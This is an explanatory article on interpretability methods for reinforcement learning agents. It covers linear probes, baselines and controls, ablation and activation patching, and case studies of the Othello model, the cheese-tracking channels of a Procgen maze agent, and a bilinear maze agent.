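# Linear Probes and Causal Tests of World-State Representations in Reinforcement Learning Agents

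## What a linear probe shows about an agent's activations, and what it leaves open

Researchers train a linear probe, a small statistical model, on a neural network's internal activity to find out which facts they can read from it. In work on reinforcement learning agents, these are usually facts about the world state, meaning the aspects of the environment that matter to the task, such as where an object lies. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not whether the network computed it or merely passed it along from the input, or whether the agent acts on it.

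A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation of its environment and picks an action, and it occasionally earns a reward. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. The agent picks actions using a neural network, called the policy network, which takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Training doesn't specify what the network should keep track of. For example, an agent that earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese in a maze gets no instruction to represent the cheese's location. If the network represents the location anyway, either training built that representation or it is left over from the image the agent received.

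Most of the agents in this literature observe an image or a grid, and their networks are largely convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Each number is an activation, and it is high where the local pattern matches the filter. The layer's whole output is a block of channels × height × width. Because the same filter passes over every position, a channel keeps the spatial layout of the input, so its top left corner corresponds to the top left corner of the input. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each of its layers has 32 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, with one position per square of the board. Each layer therefore has 2,048 activations at any moment, none of which is labelled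 with what it represents.

### The probe and its scores

Write h for the activations at one place in the network, as a list of numbers. For a feature with several classes (an object lies to the left, to the right, nowhere) the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one offset per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes a single row is enough: the score is z = w·h + b and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z). For a numerical feature, such as a ball's horizontal position, the probe is a regression,

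ŷ = w·h + b

and researchers often fit it by ridge regression, which minimises Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². The second term keeps the weights small. In either case the weight vector w is the probe direction. Moving h along it raises the score, and moving h at right angles to it changes nothing that the probe can register.

Fitting changes only the probe's weights and offsets. No training signal flows from the probe back into the network, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system. Researchers run the agent, record its activations, label each record with the true value from the environment, fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on the rest. Because neighbouring frames of an episode are almost identical, Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*,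 splits the data 70 to 30 by episode, so that no episode appears in both parts.

A probe can take the whole block of activations as input, with a separate weight for every channel at every position, or only the channels at one square, with the same weights for all squares. Bush and colleagues' smallest probe takes one square at a time, so for a feature with five classes it has 32 channels × 5 classes = 160 weights.

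In a made-up example, a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. Channel 1 is high at the goal and at walls, and channel 2 is high only at walls. The linear probe for "the goal is on this square" has weights w = (2, −2) and offset b = −1.

| Square | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score | Probability of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (floor) | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Top right (goal) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
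| Bottom left (wall) | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Bottom right (floor) | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.23 |

Only the goal square has a value above one half. Channel 1 alone could not have singled out the goal, because its highest value is on the wall. The goal's position can be read from the difference between the channels, so someone looking at one channel at a time could easily miss it.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases the probe gets right. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. On an 8 × 8 board with one goal, a probe that outputs "no goal" everywhere is right on 63 of 64 squares, or 98.4%. The F1 score is calculated separately for each class. For the "goal" class, it combines precision P (the share of squares marked as goal that are goals) with recall R (the share of goal squares that the probe marks as goal) as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1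 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The probe that always outputs "no goal" has an F1 of 0 for "goal" and 0.99 for "no goal", so its macro F1 is about 0.5. Bush and colleagues report macro F1 because their classes are also imbalanced, since the agent leaves many squares untouched on most Sokoban boards.

For regression, the usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the mean of the true values. Perfect prediction gives 1 and always guessing the mean gives 0. If an object lies in columns 1, 2 and 3 of three test images and the probe outputs 1.5, 2 and 2.5, R² is 0.75. If it outputs 3, 2 and 1, R² is −3. Negative values are common on held-out data and mean that the probe does worse than always guessing the mean.

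### What a high score has to beat

Suppose the cheese is visible in the agent's observation and a probe on the tenth layer finds it with 99% accuracy. The information was already in the input. Alain and Bengio explain this with the data processing inequality, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Later layers can lose information about the input but can never add any, though they can change its form. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion on the savannah with the raw hexadecimal contents of an image file. The file contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to run only from the picture. A linear probe measures how accessible a feature is to a linear model, and the feature may be accessible because the network made it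 so or because it was already accessible in the input.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of networks that simulate Atari games, reports both cases. In Breakout, a linear probe on the raw pixels already predicts the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9989, so the 0.9994 from a probe on one network's activations is no evidence that the network computed the position. For the ball's horizontal position, R² is −1.31 from the raw pixels and 0.85 from the network, a gap that does need explaining.

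The first baseline an agent study needs is a probe trained on the raw observation. Bush and colleagues include one to separate what the agent represents from what the probe could have worked out by itself. An even simpler baseline is the rate of the most frequent class. Allchin uses it to define recovery, (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the majority-class rate. Recovery measures how much of the gap between the majority rate and perfect accuracy the probe closes. This correction can reverse a ranking. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT, a language model, and reached 93.5% accuracy for named-entity labels and 85.1% for whether a word starts a phrase. The majority rates are 86.1% and 59.3%, which give recoveries of 0.53 and 0.63, so the feature with the lower accuracy is better decoded by Allchin's measure.

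An untrained network of the same architecture is another baseline, and often a strong one. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, the randomly initialised layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random filters combine the input in many new ways, and some of those combinations happen to be easier for a linear probe to use. If a probe does well on the trained network but badly on both the raw observation and the untrained network, that is decent evidence that training made the feature accessible.

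The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Shuffling all labels at random is a crude check that catches leaks between training and test data but little else, because no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels on new cases. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a more sensitive test. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so a probe can solve this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging with activations from the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%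 and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising tags. Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object to control tasks because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser, and because the task looks nothing like natural language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for anything else. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would probably give each maze layout a fixed random label. However, a small linear probe with plenty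 of data has less room to memorise, and with agents the comparison with the raw observation is usually more informative than a control task.

A low probe score also needs a point of comparison. Allchin sets a ceiling by training the same architecture with full supervision to output a task's hidden state, meaning the facts that the agent's current observation doesn't show. If the supervised network scores high and the probe on the agent stays near the majority rate, the agent failed to learn something its architecture could have represented.

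### Decodable and causally used

A feature is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations on new data. A representation is causally used if altering it changes the agent's behaviour in the way we would expect from its supposed content. A probe score, however well controlled, cannot show that a decodable feature is causally used. Belinkov attributes this to the probing procedure, in which researchers train the probe separately on the activations of an already trained network and do not use the network's own output to compute the probe's score.

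Probes can recover information that a model doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained language models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Elazar and colleagues removed the information about where phrases start from BERT's last layer and found that the model's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.00% to 94.21%. The feature had a recovery of 0.63 but contributed nothing at that point in the network, although an earlier layer may have used it.

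Testing for use therefore takes an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights while the network runs. The simplest is ablation: set a component, say one channel, to zero or to its mean and watch what happens to the behaviour. To ablate a probe direction instead of a channel, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it,

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

with ŵ the probe direction scaled to length one. In the two-channel example this sends the goal square from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the wall to (0.95, 0.95) and both floor squares to (0.05, 0.05). The probe's score is now −1 everywhere. No new linear probe can single out the goal either, because what remains is one number per square and the goal's number sits between the others.

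That last step succeeded only because the example has two channels and one copy of the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how it fails in general. If a network writes a feature y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate, ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. The effect on behaviour depends on which copy the rest of the network uses. In small sequence models trained to track a hidden state, Jiang refitted the probe after removing its direction and recovered the original accuracy in every case checked (1.000 before and after in one, 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another). Finding no change in behaviour after such an ablation is therefore no evidence that the model can do without the feature, and a large change doesn't prove that the model needs it.

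The remedy is to erase a linear subspace rather than a single direction. In iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues used for the BERT experiment, a researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats the majority rate. On two of Jiang's tasks, removing one direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the subspace eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated under 4%. The erasure was rarely complete, because the procedure often reached its limit of 100 directions first, but the contrast with the random subspaces is strong evidence that the loss depended on which directions were removed rather than how many.

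The comparison with random subspaces is necessary. To erase the grammatical relation between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. On its own, the gap between 7.1% and 12.3% seems to be weak evidence for their conclusion that grammatical relations matter for prediction. The evidence is much stronger for coarse parts of speech, where accuracy was 61.9% after erasure and 89.7% with the random control.

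Replacing activations with zeros or means, or erasing a subspace, can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Resampling reduces this problem by replacing activations with those that the same network computed on another input. For example, one might insert the activations from a maze with the cheese in the opposite corner and see where the agent goes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists five names for the technique, including activation patching and resample ablation. Because a network can combine information from several places, changing one place at a time can miss interactions between them. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out which interactions such a test misses in idealised networks. With linear-plus-offset connections, the test misses 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic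 interactions when there are two places, and 71.4% when there are five.

Removal shows at most that something was needed. Adding a direction tests the content as well:

h′ = h + αŵ

where α sets the strength. If w is the probe direction for "the goal is here", adding it at an empty square should make the agent behave as though the goal lay there. In the example, adding (0.5, −0.5) to the top left square moves it from (0.1, 0.0) to (0.6, −0.5) and its score from −0.8 to 1.2. The probe now registers a goal. It also shows a risk, since many layers never produce negative activations, and −0.5 may be a value the rest of the network has never had to handle. Work on Sokoban agents has produced a more economical edit, which moves the activation only as far as the probe's output requires.

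Any large enough edit to an activation changes behaviour, so an added direction needs a control of equal size. The standard control is a norm-matched random direction, which is a random vector of the same length as the edit. Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the same square is an edit of equal length, and the probe's score stays at −0.8. Allchin applies this control to agents by editing the activation along the direction of the decoded state, checking whether the preferred action changes as the task's rules predict, and comparing the result with that of a random edit of the same length. In language models, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that learned directions had a mean effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, while norm-matched random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost none.

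A single random vector is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction moved the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The probe's direction still did far more, 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, but a weaker effect could have been indistinguishable from the random shift. A random vector of the same length as the probe's may also disturb the network by a different amount, because activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Jiang therefore adds random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's. Another control is an edit aimed at a different target. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a network that simulates two colliding objects and required the intended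 edit to be distinguishable from no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at something else. Their edits to an object's velocity passed this test but their edits to its position failed, which suggests the test is not trivial to pass.

### From probes to the Othello model

Belinkov traces the idea of training a classifier on a network's internal representations to two 2015 studies of word embeddings. In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image classifiers, gave the probe its name, and placed one at every layer. They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, even though the training objective applies directly only to the last layer. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang questioned what probes show. Most work on agents is modelled on a board-game study that combined probing with intervention.

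Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict legal next moves in Othello. They trained it on 20 million random but legal games, each given only as a list of moves, without the board or the rules. The trained network failed to predict a legal move in 0.01% of cases. Li and colleagues then used probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of at least 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 26% on the untrained one.

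The researchers then used gradient descent to alter the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. They let the network continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 0.12 predicted moves were wrong, against 2.68 without the edit. The result held on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 against 2.59), where memorised games could hardly have helped. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board representation, because the altered board determines a specific list of legal moves and the network's predictions closely matched it.

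Li and colleagues' linear probes did poorly because of how the discs were labelled, a simpler explanation than the one they supposed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and black or white to move is also coded as +1 or −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which no weighted sum of them can equal. So a linear probe can score low because the researcher picked the wrong description of the feature. With the new labels, the edit became a single vector addition at each layer and worked as well as the gradient method, leaving 0.10 errors.

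Later work has extended and qualified the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, concluded that seven language models trained on Othello all recover the board layout. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller Othello models and found the board linearly decodable even in very shallow ones, but the models used it causally only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game. Nanda and colleagues noticed that late in a game the network often computes legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so using the complete board cannot be its only way of finding them.

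These studies are starting points for the work on agents. The Othello network is trained to predict moves rather than to earn reward. Its input is a list of moves that never includes the board, so the network must have computed any board decoded from its activations. A maze agent receives a picture that already shows the cheese, so the cheese is much easier to decode, but decoding it is much weaker evidence until someone intervenes on the activations.

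## Eleven channels that follow the cheese in a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work. It studies an agent that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and identifies eleven channels in the agent's network that follow the cheese's location. Editing those channels changed where the mouse went. To the team's knowledge, nobody had located a goal representation inside a trained policy network before. Later work builds on this study, including *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which examines an agent with several targets. The team picked the channels by inspecting them rather than by using probes, and almost all their evidence comes from interventions. This evidence shows that the channels affect the agent's behavior, which a probe alone can't show, but it doesn't measure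 how accurately they encode the cheese's location, as a probe would.

### The maze and the corner

The maze is one of 16 simple video games in Procgen, a benchmark that tests whether agents can handle levels they haven't met before. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, introduced it. A program generates each level afresh. In Maze, a mouse has to reach the only piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares and have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The agent receives the whole maze as a 64 × 64 colour image. All Procgen games share 15 action outputs, but in Maze these produce only five different actions, which are moving in one of the four directions and staying put.

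In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested it with the cheese at random places. The mouse could still solve the mazes, but it ran past the cheese to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its skills but uses them to reach something other than what earned the reward. The reward could not favour the cheese over the corner because the two were always in the same place during training. Researchers still use the task, for example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds it as Cheese in the Corner.

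Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such agents. The cheese was on a random free square in the top right 1 × 1 region for the first agent, the 2 × 2 region for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 × 5 agent, which has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Its case is less clear-cut than the 1 × 1 agent's, because reaching the 5 × 5 region earns no reward by itself. The mouse still has to find the cheese there, so training did reward attention to the cheese, at least near the corner.

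Mini and colleagues tested the mouse in 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances together predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This is 38% fewer errors than always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. It is odd that the straight-line distance from the decision square helps predict the outcome, since only the walking distance should matter to an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly. Cheese that is close in the picture but far away through the maze still seems to attract the mouse.

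### Picking channels by eye

The eleven channels are among the 128 at the output of a residual block, a group of layers with a skip connection around it, about halfway through the network. All information reaching the later layers passes through this point. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid, so there are 32,768 activations in total. The game's grid is 25 × 25, so an activation doesn't correspond neatly to one maze square.

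The team had described the search earlier in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023). They used a maze editor with a display of the activations that updated whenever they changed the maze. While looking through the channels, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, with no other visible effect. The team then went through the other channels and selected every one with a positive patch that moved with the cheese. The full set was channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

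Here a person did the decoding instead of a probe, with no score or cut-off for what counted as following the cheese. Because the cheese is visible in the input, the case for these channels depends on the effect of changing them.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues started from a strict hypothesis: the contents of the eleven channels depend on the position of the cheese and on nothing else. If so, activations from any other maze with the cheese in the same place should do just as well. They tested this by resampling:

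1. Take a maze A and place the mouse at its decision square.
2. Generate a maze B with different walls. Put the cheese either at the same coordinates as in A or somewhere else.
3. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
4. Run the network on A, but overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values from B and let the later layers continue as normal.
5. Check whether the most probable action has changed.

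Over 200 mazes, the top action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in B was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 40% measures how often the action changed, not how often the mouse then walked towards the cheese of maze B. It shouldn't be expected to reach 100%, because in some mazes the mouse was already heading for the corner, and in others the new cheese position lies down the same branch as the old one. The paper relies on example mazes to show where the mouse went. When the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, it mostly went to the top right instead, much as it often passes up real cheese that is far from the corner.

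Under the strict hypothesis, the 11% should have been zero. Maze B shares only the cheese position with maze A, so the eleven channels must also carry something else that later layers use, perhaps about the walls. It is hard to tell how much from this number, because two actions can be almost equally probable at a decision square, and a tiny disturbance is then enough to change which is more probable. Mini and colleagues conclude that the other information has a weak effect.

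A second measurement gave less favorable results. For 30 mazes, they computed the average change in action probabilities over all free squares, then repeated the test with eleven other randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

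Cheese position matters for the chosen channels and makes almost no difference for the others, as the team hoped. But 0.88 is 70% of 1.26, so on this measure most of the disturbance is unrelated to where the cheese is. Turner, Mini and colleagues report that Turner found these results somewhat weaker than the hypothesis predicted, and they suggest two plausible reasons. They may have picked channels that have large effects in general, and an average over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. Overall, the resampling is good evidence that the rest of the network takes the cheese's position from these channels, but it also shows that the channels carry more than the cheese's position.

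### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

Resampling replaces 2,816 activations at once (eleven grids of 256). Mini and colleagues also tried changing just one activation in channel 55, setting it to +5.5 at the grid position for a square of their choice and leaving the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often walked to the chosen region and ignored the real cheese. The researchers had tuned the value by hand on one maze. The intervention didn't always work, and squares far from the route between the starting corner and the top right were the hardest to steer towards.

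To put a number on this, they took the shortest path from the start to a target square and computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the agent takes the correct step aᵢ at square sᵢ. For a path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.243 and its cube root, P, is 0.62. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable. The researchers removed the cheese and targeted every square of each maze in turn. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 for each.

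P is a probability per step, so the chance of walking straight to the target is much lower. On a ten-step path, that chance is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, when P = 0.647. It is 2.6% when P = 0.695, so editing ten more channels about doubles it. The mouse reaches the target more often than this because it can come back after a wrong turn. In the comments under the blog post, a team member guessed, without running the numbers, that edits of about eleven activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for the bottom right. The edits raised P above that of the unedited agent at every distance from the usual route.

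Even with these limits, the edit is better evidence of what channel 55 contains than setting the channel to zero. Raising one value in the channel sends the mouse to a particular place, and raising a neighbouring value by the same amount sends it to a neighbouring place. Each target is a control for the others, since a general disturbance of the network would not send the mouse to whichever square the researcher chose. So by the standard of causal use, the agent uses the position in channel 55.

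A commenter on the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Grietzer appears to have answered that different cheese channels seem to feed computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for example, has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. The retargeting result can't settle the question, because a mouse with a false belief about the cheese's location would walk to the same square as a mouse with a new goal.

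Mini and colleagues also compared their edits with moving the real cheese to the target square. Moving the cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, and they infer that the network has further cheese-tracking circuits outside the eleven channels. They are probably right, but the edit could instead be weaker because it raises only one value per channel, to a level chosen by hand, while real cheese changes the channels in more detail. Everything the later layers receive passes through this point, so the missing effect must come either from the other 117 channels or from details of the eleven that the edit doesn't reproduce. Putting real activations from a maze with the cheese at the target into only the eleven channels, and measuring P again, would help to distinguish these explanations.

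### Subtracting one forward pass from another

The team's earliest intervention required no knowledge of individual channels. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The result is the cheese vector, which has one number for each of the 32,768 activations. Turner, Mini and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network of two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1). In later runs, the team subtracted the cheese vector from the activations or added it to them.

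At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the result there is trivial. This is no longer guaranteed once the mouse has moved, so later squares provide a real test. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so the vector's effect isn't one that any disturbance would produce.

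Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Grietzer suggested that the vector encodes "cheese at this location", so subtracting it removes the network's information about the cheese there, while adding it gives the later layers no new information. If so, a vector from one maze should also work in another with the cheese in the same place, and it does, as long as the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as if the cheese had been removed in some mazes, but not in a few others, so this explanation can't be complete.

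This makes the cheese vector weaker evidence about goals. As another commenter pointed out, the same subtraction on the input image would erase the cheese. The subtraction may work halfway through the network only because the network is still processing the image at that point. The vector also can't substitute for a probe direction, because it contains everything that changes when cheese appears in one particular maze, whether or not those changes reliably indicate the cheese's position in other mazes.

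Turner made a second vector, this one for the top-right corner. He edited a maze so that an open path reached the extreme top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away, which the blinding explanation doesn't obviously explain. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector in the same run produced both effects.

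### What looking at channels can miss

The team searched for channels with a patch of activation that moves with the cheese, but a channel can matter for reaching the cheese without showing that pattern. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) found such a channel in the same agent by comparing activations on two mazes that differ in a single wall, so the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed strongly between the two. When the sum of its activations over the whole grid is high, the mouse goes up.

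When the mouse was at a decision square and the channel's sum was above 30, the cheese lay upwards 99.5% of the time in mazes with the cheese in the training region. In mazes with the cheese outside that region, it lay upwards only 39% of the time, but the mouse still went up 95% of the time. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. So this channel is part of the reason the mouse misses the cheese. Someone looking for channels with a patch on the cheese would have passed it over.

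Information spread across several channels is even harder to spot. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues' study and saw no channel in its first layer that activated specifically at the cheese or the mouse. They then treated each position as a list of 64 numbers, one per channel, and grouped similar positions together. This let them pick out the cheese and the mouse by comparing the groups with the input image, though the automatic grouping scattered the mouse's pixels. The same method gave no clear picture at channel 55's layer. The first-layer result is a real case of what the two-channel example illustrated, where the goal could be read only from the difference between channels.

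A linear probe would weigh all 128 channels together, and researchers could compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the raw image. Probes could also help with the question that the retargeting experiment left open. If a probe trained on only the other 117 channels could still predict the cheese's position, that information would be available outside the eleven, but researchers would need a further intervention to show that the agent uses it there. Turner, Mini and colleagues mention unreleased work by MacDiarmid on linear probes. Researchers did start with probes when they looked for the cheese representation in a second maze agent, which was built with bilinear layers that multiply two linear functions of their input.

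## Probing every layer of a second maze agent for the cheese

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained linear probes at 22 places in another Maze agent, which they call Bimpala. It was trained on the ordinary version of the game, so it was rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it lay, unlike the mouse that ran to the corner. The probes detect almost perfectly whether one particular square contains cheese, from the first layer to the last convolutional block. These scores are less informative than they look, because a linear probe could probably have found the cheese directly in the image.

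### A network built to be traced

Bimpala is short for "bilinear IMPALA". *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system of that name for spreading training over many machines. Researchers now also use the name for the larger of the two networks tested with it, which has 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters. Cobbe and colleagues made this network the default for Procgen. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) describes its three sequences, each of which has a convolution, then max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and here halves the grid's width and height), then two residual blocks of two convolutions each. After the third sequence, a fully connected layer combines the activations from all positions. Two output layers then compute the logits (the scores that softmax turns into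 action probabilities) and the value (the agent's estimate of its future reward).

Between its layers the ordinary network applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Which numbers become zero depends on the input, so the weights alone don't show how a layer's output depends on its input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, name this as a reason why computations are hard to trace through a network. Bilinear layers avoid the problem by multiplying two linear functions instead. Leaving out the offsets, one output of each kind of layer is

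ReLU: max(0, w·x)

bilinear: (u·x)(v·x)

With two inputs and the weights u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the bilinear output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². This formula holds for every input, so a researcher can see from the weights alone that the first input raises the output and the second lowers it.

Oozeer and colleagues see probing as correlational and as giving only coarse control over an agent, so they changed the architecture to let them trace a probe back into the weights that produce what it reads. In Bimpala, they replaced each convolution and its ReLU with a gated convolution, which multiplies the outputs of two convolutions position by position. They changed the fully connected layer in the same way and removed some layers, so each residual block has a single gated convolution with a skip connection around it. They kept max pooling and leave open how their analysis would handle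 it.

To test whether the new design could play well, Oozeer and colleagues trained Bimpala and an equally simplified ReLU network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used the easy levels of four Procgen games: Maze, Heist (collecting keys to reach a gem), Plunder (shooting at enemy ships) and Dodgeball. Bimpala matched the ReLU network and sometimes did better. It generally learned faster and spread its probability over fewer actions, but its value output predicted its returns less well. The paper shows these results as training curves and reports no repeated runs, so they support only the conclusion that the bilinear layers did no obvious harm. Even that wasn't guaranteed for a simplified network, since Cobbe and colleagues found that a smaller network of a different design almost completely failed to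 train on Procgen's hard levels.

### Scores by layer

For the probes, Oozeer and colleagues used 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8, 14) and 2,000 mazes with no cheese. Each probe predicts whether there is cheese at (8, 14). The table lists the F1 scores, in percent, for the three sequences.

| Place in the sequence | First sequence | Second sequence | Third sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
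| Max pooling | 99.88 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Gated convolution inside block 1 | 59.28 | 42.75 | 69.07 |
| Output of block 1 | 99.88 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Gated convolution inside block 2 | 69.07 | 0.00 | 40.12 |
| Output of block 2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The initial convolution before the first sequence scores 99.88. After the third sequence, the gated fully connected layer scores 68.36, the logits 81.20 and the value output 2.73.

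A score of 68 or 69 may look like a partial success, but a probe can reach it without any information. Suppose it outputs "cheese" for every maze. Half of the mazes have cheese, so its precision is 0.5. It misses none of them, so its recall is 1, and

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

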